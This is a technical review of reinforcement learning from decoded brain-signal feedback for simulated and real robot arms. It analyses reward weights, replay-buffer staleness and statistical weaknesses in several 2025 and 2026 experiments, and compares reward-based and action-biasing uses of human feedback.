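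If the top-rated moves are also the best moves for the task, the advantage function adds nothing to the reward for those moves and penalises others, so the best policy stays the same at any weight. Unlike 0.5 − p, it doesn't let the agent earn reward by loitering, because the advantage is never positive, and it gives the agent no reason to end an episode early, because a move with zero penalty is always available.

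An added reward can change the best policy when the labels rank the wrong move first in some states. Suppose the only turn that leads to the goal scores 0.5 below another move, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. If the label scores are multiplied by a weight of 3, taking the turn loses 1.5 in added reward and gains only 1 from the goal, so the agent gets a higher total reward by following the top-rated moves and never reaching the goal.

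### Fading the human term

To limit such damage, Xu and colleagues made the weight fall as training went on:

α = 3·exp(−episode/80)

The weight is 3 at the start, about 1.1 after 80 episodes and below 0.1 after 273. In the example above, the penalty for the correct turn falls below the reward for winning after about 33 episodes. The weight stays constant within an episode, so the shaping part still cancels.

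They compared this schedule with adding the two rewards, which means a constant weight of 1. For the two viewers they tested, the fading weight made training much more stable and faster. But the two versions also start at different weights, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the fading itself contributed. Removing t slowed learning in every case. The full method also beat a simpler one that trained a network to predict the yes-or-no labels directly.

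Xu and colleagues report that their method made training 2.25 times as fast as training without human feedback. They measured speed by the number of episodes an agent needed to win 32 games in a row, using feedback from five viewers and repeating the training with ten random seeds. They chose the values 3 and 80 because these worked best in the experiments, so part of the gain may come from tuning the schedule to this maze.

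The saving in human effort is easier to check. With 20 watched games, the method needed an average of 506 labels per viewer, 75.56 per cent fewer than the 2,070 needed with full access. At one move every 1.5 seconds, that cuts the watching time from about 52 minutes to 13. The agents also learned faster than with full access, but the two methods differ in how they turn labels into rewards as well as in how many labels they use.

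Fading out the added reward suits a maze where the only aim is to reach the goal. In the can task, it would gradually remove the incentive to avoid the bottle. The arm might still avoid the bottle for a while, but further training would favour the shorter path.

### Old rewards in the replay buffer

If the weight on the human term changes during training, an agent that learns from stored experience can learn from outdated rewards. Suppose a move in the first episode has a human term of −0.5, a weight of about 3 and no task reward, so the agent stores a total of about −1.5. By episode 240 the weight has fallen to 0.15, and the same move should have a reward of about −0.07. If the buffer holds only the old total, the agent keeps learning from a penalty 20 times too large.

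The effect on a whole batch can also be large. If the buffer still contains all of the first 160 episodes in equal amounts, the average weight in its stored rewards is about 1.3, while the scheduled weight has fallen to 0.4. After 400 episodes, the average is 0.6 and the scheduled weight is 0.02. The human term fades much more slowly than the designer intended. Xu and colleagues' agent was a type of deep Q-network, which normally uses a replay buffer, but they don't explain how they handled its stored rewards. If the weight rose during training, as Kim and colleagues suggest, old experience would instead give the human term too little influence.

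The remedy is to store r_env and r_h separately and calculate r_env + α·r_h with the current weight whenever the agent draws a batch. Storing p as well lets the designer change the rule for r_h later. If the decoder changes during training, the old values of p go out of date, and recalculating them requires the original EEG windows.

Bahrpeyma explains that combining an old Φ(s) with a newly calculated Φ(s′) in a potential-based reward breaks the cancellation, so the software should recalculate both with the same version of the potential. Even then, the critic's Q-values reflect the earlier rewards until it has learned from the new ones. If the weight or the potential changes faster than the critic can learn, the policy follows outdated values.

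## What the experiments found about the weight

Two experiments from 2025 trained simulated arms on the composite reward at several values of the feedback weight α. In July, Kim and colleagues found that the arm in the can task learned best at 0.7, the largest weight they tried. In November, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* reported that 0.3 worked best on a similar task. At 0.5, the arm succeeded less often than one trained without the feedback term.

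### The can experiment

Kim and colleagues trained a Kinova Gen2 arm for 150,000 steps with each of three rewards: the sparse one, the hand-written dense one, and the sparse one plus the human term. For the human term, they used a decoder for each of the 12 people in the EEG dataset and trained with five random seeds per decoder, for 60 runs. At regular intervals, they tested each policy on five attempts.

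| Part of training | Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Path deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Sparse | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.36 ± 0.20 | 0.74 ± 0.26 |
| | Dense | 0.06 ± 0.18 | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.50 ± 0.32 |
| | Sparse + human term | 0.02 ± 0.12 | 0.59 ± 0.29 | 0.48 ± 0.20 |
| Middle third | Sparse | 0.01 ± 0.05 | 0.48 ± 0.28 | 0.53 ± 0.21 |
| | Dense | 0.25 ± 0.41 | 0.71 ± 0.27 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
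| | Sparse + human term | 0.17 ± 0.30 | 0.57 ± 0.23 | 0.45 ± 0.19 |
| Last third | Sparse | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.60 ± 0.29 | 0.52 ± 0.17 |
| | Dense | 0.54 ± 0.45 | 0.74 ± 0.24 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |
| | Sparse + human term | 0.39 ± 0.39 | 0.59 ± 0.21 | 0.45 ± 0.10 |

*Path efficiency* is the length of an ideal path divided by the length of the path the arm took. *Path deviation* is the root-mean-square distance between the two paths.

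The gain over the sparse reward is large. If the spreads are standard deviations across runs, the late success rate of 0.39 has a standard error of about 0.05 with 60 runs, and the sparse-reward arms almost never succeeded. The comparison with the dense reward is much less certain. Kim and colleagues call the two success rates comparable, but the dense reward doesn't use a decoder, so its figure may come from only five runs. In that case, the gap of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.21, and the dense reward could be far better or slightly worse.

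The path measures are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues say the low path deviation confirms that the brain signal steered the arm towards paths people would prefer. However, the researchers chose the ideal path themselves, and the dense reward already encouraged the arm to follow an optimal path. The table has no column for collisions or distance from the obstacles, although the preference for clearance was the reason for the experiment. The arm's path efficiency was also lower than with the dense reward, which Kim and colleagues explain by saying they aimed to match the user's preferences, not find the shortest path. Either a wide detour around the bottle or aimless wandering could lower the efficiency. The sparse arms, which never delivered the can late in training, scored about the same.

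Kim and colleagues then compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. They describe 0.1 as the default, so the table presumably shows results for that weight. The arm improved slowly at 0.1, did moderately better at 0.4, and learned fastest and reached the highest return at 0.7. They report only learning curves for this comparison, not success rates, so it is unclear how many more cans the arm delivered at 0.7. They scored all three weights with the same test reward, which counted success, collisions and closeness to the expert path, so a larger weight couldn't raise the score just by adding more human reward. Since 0.7 was the largest weight they tested, a larger one might have done better.

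The master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) reports an identical table and the same comparison of weights. It describes the July experiment again, so it doesn't count as a replication.

### Five weights on a second task

The November experiment used a seven-joint arm, a table with fixed obstacles and a marked goal area. Training lasted 250,000 steps. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* compares the sparse reward with five weights on the human term, but has no dense-reward condition.

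| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 0.65 ± 0.24 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 0.77 ± 0.25 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

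The success rate was highest at α = 0.3, but the evidence for a peak there is weak. The paper doesn't give the number of runs per row. With 60 runs per row, the lead of 0.15 over the sparse reward would be about two standard errors. With five, it would be about half a standard error. In either case, the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are indistinguishable. Choosing the best of several noisy results also exaggerates its success rate. If all five weights were equally good, the highest of the five averages would still exceed the true value by about 0.06 with 60 runs per row, and by about 0.22 with five. The drop between 0.3 and 0.5 is better supported. It would be about three standard errors with 60 runs per row, but less than one with five.

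The success rates also vary almost as much as they could. Values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.37 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.48, and the table gives 0.45, so most of the values must be close to 0 or 1. Perhaps some arms learned the task and others never did. Alternatively, the table may average over all of training, with each arm failing at first and succeeding later. An arm that failed until step 195,000 and then always succeeded would average 0.22 over 250,000 steps, while one that switched at step 157,500 would average 0.37. In that case, the human term would have made learning faster without making the trained arm any better. The paper's remark that the sparse-reward agents "eventually learn the task" fits this explanation.

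After choosing 0.3, the researchers trained arms at that weight with each of the 12 decoders, using five seeds per decoder. They report faster learning and higher returns with nearly every decoder, but again show only curves, without success rates. They don't say whether these returns include the human term. If they do, the added reward itself could account for part of the improvement. It could come to about 50 points over 1,000 steps if p averaged 0.33, as it might on the original mix of recordings. The lower return at α = 0.5 is some evidence against this explanation, because a larger weight would have added more reward.

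### What the collision counts can support

Only a weight of α = 0.5 noticeably lowered the average number of collisions, by 0.68 compared with the sparse-reward arms. At 0.3 the average fell by only 0.13, and at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 it was higher than in the sparse-reward arms. The results in the paper's table therefore don't support its conclusion that small and moderate weights consistently reduce collisions.

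Even that reduction may be due to chance. At α = 0.5, the spread is eight times the mean. Since a count can't fall below zero, a few very large values must account for most of the total. For example, the figures would fit a set of attempts in which 1.5 per cent had about 126 collisions each and the rest had none. If the software counted every step of contact at 20 steps a second, 126 collisions would be about six seconds of contact with the cereal box. In a set of 60 attempts, one such attempt would raise the average by 2.1, more than the difference between the best and worst rows in the table.

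With spreads this wide, a difference of 0.68 would need about 2,800 independent attempts per condition to reach twice its standard error. The same uncertainty applies to the weights with higher averages, so the table doesn't show that the human term caused collisions either. The share of attempts with any collision would be a steadier measure, because one long contact would count only once. The paper reports that this share was also lowest at 0.5 but gives no figures.

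Path efficiency can be high even when deliveries fail. In July, the sparse arms scored 0.60 late in training without completing a single delivery, so Kim and colleagues must have included failed attempts. An attempt that starts in the right direction but stops early can have a short path and a high score. If the November experiment used the same measure, the high efficiency at weights of 0.4 and 0.5 may partly reflect such attempts.

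The two papers also interpret path efficiency in opposite ways. The July paper treats scoring lower than the dense reward as the expected result of respecting people's preference for clearance, while the November paper treats scoring higher than the sparse reward as an improvement. Both interpretations could be right for their own task, but neither experiment measured the distance to the obstacles, which would show whether the arm was leaving more room.

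### Why 0.7 and 0.3 cannot be compared

The effect of the weight α depends on the size of the other rewards, so the two experiments don't show that the best weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If one system awards 10 points for success and another awards 1, with collision penalties in the same proportion, a weight of 0.7 in the first gives the human term the same relative influence as 0.07 in the second. Neither paper reports the sizes of its task rewards, so the same α could have quite different effects in the two experiments.

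The formula for the human term also differs, with 1 − p in July and 0.5 − p in November. At the same α, the two formulas give rewards that differ by a constant at every step, which matters if success can end an episode.

Training length could explain part of the disagreement. In November, the arms with weights of 0.4 and 0.5 improved early, then levelled off or got worse from the middle of training onward. The July experiment stopped at 150,000 steps, 60 per cent of the November total. If a high weight helps at first and does harm later, it could look best in a short experiment and worst in a long one. Training the July arms for another 100,000 steps at each weight would test this.

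The tasks probably also differed in difficulty. Sparse rewards almost never led to success in July, but gave a success rate of 0.22 in November. Strong guidance, even if poor, may help an arm that has no other way of finding the goal, but it is more likely to hurt one that can find the goal without help.

Only the weights 0.1 and 0.4 appear in both experiments, and their results conflict. In July, 0.4 gave better returns than 0.1. In November, the success rate was 0.33 at 0.1 and 0.26 at 0.4, a difference small enough to be noise. Studies would be easier to compare if researchers reported how much of the return came from the human term, alongside α and the sizes of the task rewards.

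### Noise and caution as explanations

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* suggests that high values of the weight α give poor results because they amplify noise in the decoder's output and make the arm so cautious that it avoids collisions but doesn't finish the task. The paper doesn't test either explanation directly. It also proposes high weights for robots in risky settings.

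A larger weight does amplify noise, but it amplifies the useful part of the human term by the same factor. Suppose the average p is 0.3 higher for a bad movement than for a good one, and p also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average difference in reward is then 0.3α and the noise is 0.25α, so their ratio is the same at every weight. What changes is the size of the noise relative to the task reward. With γ = 0.99, the random part of the discounted return over a long episode has a standard deviation of

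0.25α/√(1 − γ²) ≈ 1.8α

The noise in one attempt is about 0.18 at α = 0.1 and 0.89 at α = 0.5. If success gives a reward of 1 at step 100, it adds 0.37 to the return. At α = 0.5, the noise is more than twice that, so the agent will find it harder to learn that success is worthwhile.

However, random noise averages out. Over 100 comparable attempts, the noise at α = 0.5 shrinks to about 0.09, well below the value of success. Noise could therefore slow the arm's learning, but it explains less well why the arm would improve and then get worse. Random noise also doesn't favour cautious movements over bold ones. The decoder would make the arm cautious only if its errors were consistently biased, for example if it gave lower error probabilities when the arm moved cautiously. A larger α would then strengthen that unwanted incentive.

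Average collisions went up and down as the weight α rose, whereas they should have fallen if caution grew with the weight. The arms at 0.4 had both a lower success rate and more collisions than those at 0.3. Almost all the evidence for caution comes from the row for 0.5, where a few bad attempts could have changed the average. That row would also look much the same if the arms had failed to reach the obstacles or had learned to loiter.

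The researchers could separate these explanations without recording more EEG. If they averaged the decoder's output over five recordings of the same kind before computing the reward, the noise would fall by more than half, but any consistent error would remain. If success at α = 0.5 then recovered, noise would be the likely cause. To check whether the arm moves more cautiously, they could measure how far it travels, how close it comes to each obstacle and how often it collides in successful attempts.

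### Nobody watched these arms

The more basic problem is that both experiments replayed Ehrlich and Cheng's recordings of people reacting to head turns, so the human feedback didn't come from anyone watching the arm. Kim and colleagues passed "time-aligned" stretches of EEG to the decoder through a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new data overwrite the oldest. The November paper describes the recordings as "streamed sequentially". These descriptions cover how the data reached the decoder, but not which recording was paired with which movement of the arm.

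The software may have played the recordings in order, regardless of what the arm was doing. The human term would then be a constant plus noise.

The other possibility is that a rule in the simulator judged each movement and picked a recording to match. It might choose an error recording when the arm strayed from the ideal path, for instance, and a correct one otherwise. Let B be 1 when the rule judges a movement bad and 0 when it doesn't. If the decoder's average output is p_e for error recordings and p_c for correct ones, the average human term is

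0.5 − p_c − (p_e − p_c)B

With p_e = 0.65 and p_c = 0.35, this equals 0.15 for a good movement and −0.15 for a bad one. At α = 0.3, each movement the rule marks as bad earns the arm 0.09 less than a good one, plus or minus noise. The human term is a hand-written dense reward passed through an imperfect decoder. The experiment can show how much decoder error the arm tolerates, but not whether it learned what a person wants, since the rule defined which movements were wrong. It also wouldn't show that brain signals save anyone the work of writing a dense reward.

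Some indirect evidence supports a rule. A rise in success from 0.00 to 0.39 is hard to explain if the human term was unrelated to the arm's movements. Kim and colleagues also observe that more accurate decoders generally went with higher returns, which makes sense if the decoder conveyed information about the movements. But random rewards might also have helped, because chance differences in reward could make the arm keep moving in one direction for a while and explore more of the table.

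The results for weak decoders also bear on this question. Kim notes that some people's decoders were only marginally better than chance. For such a decoder, p_e and p_c are nearly equal, so the human term carries almost no information about the movement, even if a rule picked the recordings. The reports of both experiments present gains for people with weaker decoders as robustness. But if the arms also learned well with decoders close to chance, the gain must have come from something other than the decoded reactions. Publishing each decoder's accuracy next to the success rate of the arms trained with it would help settle this.

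A few more training runs would show more directly whether the brain signal guided the arm's learning. The researchers could shuffle the decoder's outputs between movements, which would keep their average and spread but remove any link with what the arm did. If the arm still learned as fast, the brain signal wasn't guiding it. They could also replace the EEG with randomly generated signals that match the decoder's accuracy. If the arm learned equally well from those, the result would depend on the rule and the error rate, and not on anything else in the EEG.

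The 12 decoders don't capture 12 people's preferences about the arm. Under leave-one-subject-out training, each decoder learns from eleven people, and any two decoders share ten of them. The decoded reactions come from the twelfth person, but they are all reactions to head turns, so even a perfect decoder couldn't reveal that one person wants five centimetres between the gripper and the bottle and another wants fifteen.

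Santaniello and colleagues also trained a simulated arm on old brain recordings, but they stored each one with the state and action that the participant was watching or controlling at the time, so the feedback matched the movement the arm was learning from. When they added the decoded signal to the reward, the arm learned little or no better than one that received the same stored experience without the signal. They describe this as consistent with the July result, but Kim and colleagues found a large gain over their own sparse baseline. The studies differ in sensor, task and learning algorithm, so the better matching may not explain why the gain disappeared.

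### Learning from people who were watching

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues had already trained a real robot on live reactions in 2017, in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*. A person chose which hand gestures meant left, right and forward, and a robot arm had to learn to move in the direction each gesture indicated. The researchers expected the person's brain to produce an ErrP when the arm moved the wrong way. The robot's only reward during this phase was 1 when the decoder detected no ErrP and 0 when it did.

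This was a much simpler problem than carrying a can. Each episode consisted of one choice among three movements, and the reward followed immediately. The learning algorithm, a *contextual bandit*, estimated the reward of each movement from measurements of the hand. It then added a bonus for movements whose rewards were still uncertain and chose the movement with the highest total.

The researchers trained the decoders on EEG from people watching preprogrammed movements, then used them while the same people controlled the robot. For each movement, the decoder checked two overlapping stretches of EEG, and the robot was rewarded only if the decoder found no error signal in either. This made rewards for wrong movements less likely but increased false alarms. With the real robot, the decoders detected 87 per cent of errors and accepted 93 per cent of correct movements. The gap in average reward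 between right and wrong movements was therefore about 80 per cent of what a perfect decoder would give, compared with 37 per cent for Ehrlich and Cheng's decoders.

Seven people each completed 60 trials with the real robot, which moved correctly in 92 per cent of them. In a simulated version with 90 trials, it moved correctly in 89 per cent and made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half. These figures overstate how much the robot learned from the live signal, because the researchers had first given the algorithm examples of each gesture from another person, with perfect simulated feedback. They tested one participant without this preparation and report that learning was still stable.

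The quality of the brain signal also affected how well the real robot did. For two participants, the decoders missed about half of the robot's errors, and the robot made six errors with one and seven with the other, compared with four or five with everyone else. Across the seven participants, the correlation between the share of errors detected and the number of errors was −0.90, as one would expect if the robot was learning from the decoded reactions. However, each participant's detection rate is based on only four to seven errors.

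In the experiment with the real robot, participants chose their gestures freely, and the researchers had to check a video afterwards to see whether each of the robot's movements had been right. Only the participant knew at the time what the robot should do, so the live reaction gave the robot information that a rule in a simulator couldn't have provided. Researchers can't use this experiment to choose α, because it had no task reward to weigh against the human one.

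## Using human feedback outside the reward

When the human term is part of the reward, the agent tries to maximise it along with success, so any error in the term becomes part of the goal. A designer can instead use the decoded reaction to adjust the agent's Q-values, choose its actions, steer its exploration or decide which stored experience it replays. All of these can speed up learning, but they differ in how much harm a wrong signal does and how long the harm lasts.

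### Knox and Stone's four methods

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways to combine human feedback with a task reward. People had already trained agents with key presses, and from these the researchers built models that predict how much reward a person would give for action a in state s. Four of the eight methods worked well enough for a second comparison in 2012. With the model's prediction written as r_h(s, a), they are:

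| Method | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reward addition | Learn from r_env + α·r_h(s, a) |
| Q augmentation | Use Q(s, a) + α·r_h(s, a) both to choose actions and to update Q |
| Action biasing | Use Q(s, a) + α·r_h(s, a) only to choose actions |
| Control sharing | With probability α, take the action with the highest r_h(s, a); otherwise let the agent choose |

The weight α stayed constant for Q augmentation but shrank after every episode for the other three methods, by 2 per cent in the 2010 experiment.

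In that experiment, agents drove a simulated car up a hill using one of two models of human feedback, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19. Over 500 episodes, action biasing earned the most task reward with both models, followed by control sharing. Reward addition and Q augmentation also beat an agent that learned from the task reward alone. In 2012, Knox and Stone added a pole-balancing task. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, with neither clearly ahead of the other, followed by Q augmentation and then reward addition. On the pole task, reward addition made no significant difference even at the best weight they tried. Action biasing and control sharing were also less sensitive to the choice of weight.

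Knox and Stone concluded that methods worked better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they altered the Q-value updates. The evidence comes from two small tasks with deliberate feedback, and one of the researchers trained the model for the pole task, but it still gives reason to doubt that the reward is the natural place for human feedback.

### What a wrong signal leaves behind

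Suppose the arm can lift the can over the bottle or slide it past. Lifting has a Q-value of 0.40 under the task reward alone, and sliding has 0.30. But the lift surprises the observer, so the decoder outputs p = 0.7 for lifting and 0.2 for sliding. With r_h = 0.5 − p and α = 0.3, the human term is −0.06 for lifting and 0.09 for sliding.

Under action biasing, the agent compares 0.34 for lifting with 0.39 for sliding, and slides. Its Q-values stay at 0.40 for lifting and 0.30 for sliding, because it updates them from the task reward only. If α decays by 2 per cent per episode, it drops below 0.2 after 21 episodes, and the agent goes back to lifting, provided it has tried lifting often enough to learn its value. Control sharing has the same advantage. Wrong advice uses up some of the agent's attempts, but the agent still learns correct values from their outcomes.

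Adding human feedback to the reward puts its error into the Q-values, along with every human reward term the agent expects later in the episode. The agent still has to unlearn both after the feedback stops.

Q augmentation can leave an error behind even when the person was right. The update corrects the sum of Q and the human term, so if the human model stays fixed, the sum settles at the true values of 0.40 for lifting and 0.30 for sliding. The bad advice then has no effect, because Q has moved to 0.46 and 0.21 to compensate. If the advice had been good, with the two values of p swapped, Q would have settled at 0.31 for lifting and 0.36 for sliding. Suddenly removing the human term would then make the agent slide the can past the bottle. To avoid this, the weight must stay constant or fade slowly enough for Q to catch up.

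Guiding the agent's actions can also backfire if its Q-values start too high. Every action the agent tries then falls in value, while untried actions keep their inflated estimates, so the actions the person recommends soon look worse than the rest. Nearly all of the eight methods tested in 2010 did better when the Q-values started low.

Advice that the system stores and reuses should lose influence over time. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) let a trainer give advice once, and the agent applied it whenever the same conditions returned. They point out that if the advice is wrong, an agent that always follows it never learns the best policy, because it never tries anything else. Removing only the wrong advice would require already knowing the solution, so their agent follows all of it less and less often. Knox and Stone's 2012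 system adjusted human influence separately for different situations. Feedback raised the human model's influence in similar situations, and that influence decayed when the trainer stopped. They had only three training runs per condition, too few to establish the size of the benefit.

### Biasing the actions of an arm

The car on the hill had three possible actions, so the agent could add a term based on human feedback to each action's Q-value before choosing. An agent controlling an arm can't compare every possible joint movement this way, so the feedback term has to influence the policy through the critic.

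Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found a way to do this for robots that a person can take over when they get stuck. The method gives a bonus b to each step the person controlled, and it trains two critics:

Q_task(s, a) = expected value of r_env + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) = expected value of r_env + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The bonus b is zero on steps the robot controlled itself. The policy learns from Q_opt, but both critics use Q_task for the value of the next state. Q_opt and Q_task therefore differ only by the bonus for the current step, which makes this a form of action biasing. An ErrP could be used the same way, with α·r_h in place of b.

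With a single critic, the bonus would also raise the value of earlier states. A bonus of 0.5 would add about 0.45 to the value of the state ten steps earlier, and those ten steps may include the mistake that made the person take over, so the robot would learn to repeat such mistakes. In simulation, the single-critic version got worse as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5, while success with two critics stayed stable.

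Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself, because corrected steps make up a smaller share of the replay buffer as people intervene less. This means the critic trains on the bonus less often, but the bonus doesn't necessarily get smaller. If only the person has made a particular movement in a given state, every stored example of it carries the bonus, and Q_opt stays too high there until the robot tries the movement itself. The policy also imitates the corrections with a fixed weight. An early misjudgement could therefore still affect the robot in a few states after the feedback ends.

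The method still worked on real robots. A two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack and succeeded in 15 of 30 test attempts. A version that imitated the corrections but gave no bonus never succeeded. In *Q-OIL*, as in most work on interventions, the person acts deliberately, so these results don't show how well the bonus would work with a decoder that is wrong a third of the time. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also keeps human corrections out of the reward, which is 10 for success and −0.05 at all other steps. In each state, it balances imitating the person against maximizing the Q-values, so the robot can copy the corrections where they are reliable and improve on them elsewhere.

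### Brain signals as a guide to exploration

Akinola and colleagues used EEG only to help a simulated wheeled robot find its goal. They trained a decoder for each person, then had the person watch the robot for 25 minutes, which produced about 1,000 noisy "correct" or "error" labels. A small neural network learned from these labels to predict which action the person would approve of in each situation. Always taking the action with the highest predicted approval gave a rough policy for crossing the room.

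The robot then learned from the task reward alone, so no one had to watch it during this stage. The reward was +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step. At the start of training, each episode had an 80 per cent chance of using the policy learned from the brain signals. That chance fell steadily to zero by the halfway point, after which the robot acted entirely on its own policy.

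Akinola and colleagues first simulated feedback that was right 55, 60 or 70 per cent of the time, with ten runs per setting, to find out how much decoder error the method tolerates. At 60 per cent and above, the robot learned about as well as one with a hand-written dense reward. A robot with only the sparse reward failed to learn the task. Feedback that is right 60 per cent of the time can produce a useful guide because the network averages labels from similar situations and the guide only has to bring the robot to the goal occasionally.

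The tests with real EEG gave a similar result. Of the seven participants' decoders, only the two below 60 per cent accuracy failed to produce a useful guide. Akinola and colleagues measured performance by *success weighted by path length*, in which a failed attempt scores 0 and a successful one scores the shortest possible path length divided by the actual length. They don't report success rates separately, so an average score of 0.5 could mean that the robot succeeded half the time by the shortest route, or every time by a route twice as long.

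A bad guide can have lasting effects even though it is used only in early episodes, because a robot that never reaches the goal during the guided phase has no successful episodes to learn from afterwards. The two participants with the more accurate decoders saw larger gains in performance as well as in speed. The tests were easy in that the goal never moved, the starting position varied by only 20 centimetres, and the best route took 17 to 19 steps. A thousand labels would cover much less of the can task, in which the arm makes small continuous movements in three dimensions.

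Guided exploration also does not correct flaws in the task reward. Episodes ended after 120 steps, so without discounting, wandering until time ran out would lose 120 points, while crashing immediately would lose 100. The guide helps the robot find the goal, which is worth far more than either outcome, but a robot that misses the goal still has an incentive to crash.

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) separated guidance from learning even more strictly. People compared two situations the robot had already reached and picked the one closer to the goal. A network learned from these choices which situations looked promising, and the robot returned to them and explored from there. The policy was trained without the human judgements, by treating whatever situation the robot reached as if it had been the goal and imitating the actions that led there.

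When the researchers added noise to simulated judgements, the robot took longer to learn but still found a solution. It also beat an agent that used the same kind of feedback as a reward. The robot chose situations at random, with more weight on the promising ones, so a wrong judgement made a useful situation less likely to be chosen but didn't rule it out. In another test, 109 people in 13 countries supplied 2,678 comparisons for a simulated kitchen task, and the robot learned faster from these than from the simulated judgements. An ErrP decoder detects a reaction to one event, so it can't supply such comparisons directly, but its error probabilities could help to rank the situations in which the events occurred.

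### Choosing which experience to replay

Human feedback can also determine how often the agent learns from each stored step. Replaying a successful grasp ten times as often doesn't change its reward but spreads its value to earlier steps sooner.

Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, using an AI model in place of a person. The model labelled short clips of the agent's behaviour according to whether they showed success at a goal or progress towards one. Steps from positively labelled clips came up more often in the training batches. On the hardest of three grid worlds, where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, an agent with ordinary replay succeeded in 20 per cent of tests, while one trained with the model's labels succeeded in all of them.

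The researchers then corrupted the judgements by demoting some of the positive clips and promoting negative ones in their place. Success stayed between 96 and 100 per cent when they demoted up to a quarter of the positive clips, but fell to between 40 and 44 per cent when they demoted half or three quarters. Random sampling provided much of this tolerance. The share of each batch selected using the judgements rose from zero to half over the first half of training. The software drew the rest at random, so every step kept at least half its normal chance of selection. Without random sampling, the agent never solved the task, even with uncorrupted judgements.

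Replay priorities can still bias the critic, though. Suppose a grasp on a slippery can works one time in ten, and the software replays the successes five times as often as the failures. Successes then make up 36 per cent of the critic's training samples, so it overestimates the grasp's value. Sharony and colleagues didn't apply the usual correction, which gives frequently replayed steps less weight in each update. After the feedback stops, the error disappears only if the software returns to uniform sampling and the critic has time to relearn.

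### The blood-oxygen experiment

In July 2026, Santaniello and colleagues compared several of these places to use feedback in one learner, using blood-oxygen recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated arm moving a cube. The arm trained with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm, and *hindsight experience replay*, which treats the cube's final position in a failed attempt as if it had been the goal. At a chosen point in training, the arm learned from the recorded steps until it had used them all, then continued with its own experience.

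The brain signal changed one quantity x at each recorded step, either the reward, the replay priority or the Q-value:

new value = (x + c·μ)·β

Here c is the decoder's confidence, μ is the typical value of x for the class of behaviour the decoder detected, and β is a scaling factor. The baseline learned from the same recorded steps without the signal.

Changing the Q-value helped most, and changing all three quantities together did similarly well. Changing the priority gave a modest but fairly consistent gain over a baseline that already prioritised steps with large prediction errors. Changing the reward made little or no difference. The signal helped most when the arm received the recordings at the start. It helped somewhat if they arrived once the arm was succeeding 20 per cent of the time, and not at all if they came later. Each learning curve is an average of only five runs.

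The difference in results between changing Q-values and changing rewards may not be due to where the feedback was added. Santaniello and colleagues describe the Q-value method as changing the target of the critic's update, which is r + γQ(s′, a′). Adding a number to that target has the same effect as adding it to r. The size of the number differs, however, because μ is a typical Q-value in one case and a typical reward in the other. This task normally gives −1 per step until the cube is in place, so with γ = 0.98, a policy that never succeeds has a Q-value of −50. The change to the Q-value could therefore have been up to 50 times as large as the change to the reward. Hindsight replay also recalculates rewards when it swaps the goal, which could have erased some of the reward changes. Testing larger reward changes would show whether size explains the difference in results.

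To check that the gains came from the brain signal, the researchers flipped the decoder's yes-or-no output with increasing probability. As this noise increased, performance with changed Q-values fell towards the baseline, while performance with changed rewards stayed the same. This supports their conclusion that the signal carried useful information. But flipping the output half the time makes it random, and at that level the arms trained on two-class decoders did about as well as those trained on three-class decoders. The three-class arms still beat the baseline in most tests using data from people who only watched. Some of the gain in those tests may therefore have come from the change in the size of the Q-values, regardless of what the decoder detected.

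These results are only weak evidence against EEG rewards. Blood oxygen changes seconds later than an ErrP would appear, so a reward based on it may be assigned to the wrong movement. Hindsight replay already lets an arm learn from failure, which leaves less for a human reward to add. The soft actor-critic arms in the EEG experiments did not use hindsight replay, and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* found that the added reward made them learn faster. Those arms also received a human reward at every training step, while Santaniello and colleagues' arm received one only for a limited set of recorded steps. Running all the methods on the same EEG data with the same learner would be a fairer comparison.

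### Faster learning or a learned preference

If the task reward already describes what the person wants, it makes sense to keep the human signal out of the reward. The agent then can't raise its score by triggering favourable decoder outputs, and a poor decoder mostly just slows training. With action biasing, the zero point of the human term also doesn't matter, because adding the same constant to every action's value doesn't change their order.

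In the can task, the reward omits the person's wish for clearance. Guidance that fades out helps the arm learn sooner, but the arm then drifts back to the short route, as it does when a human term in the reward fades out.

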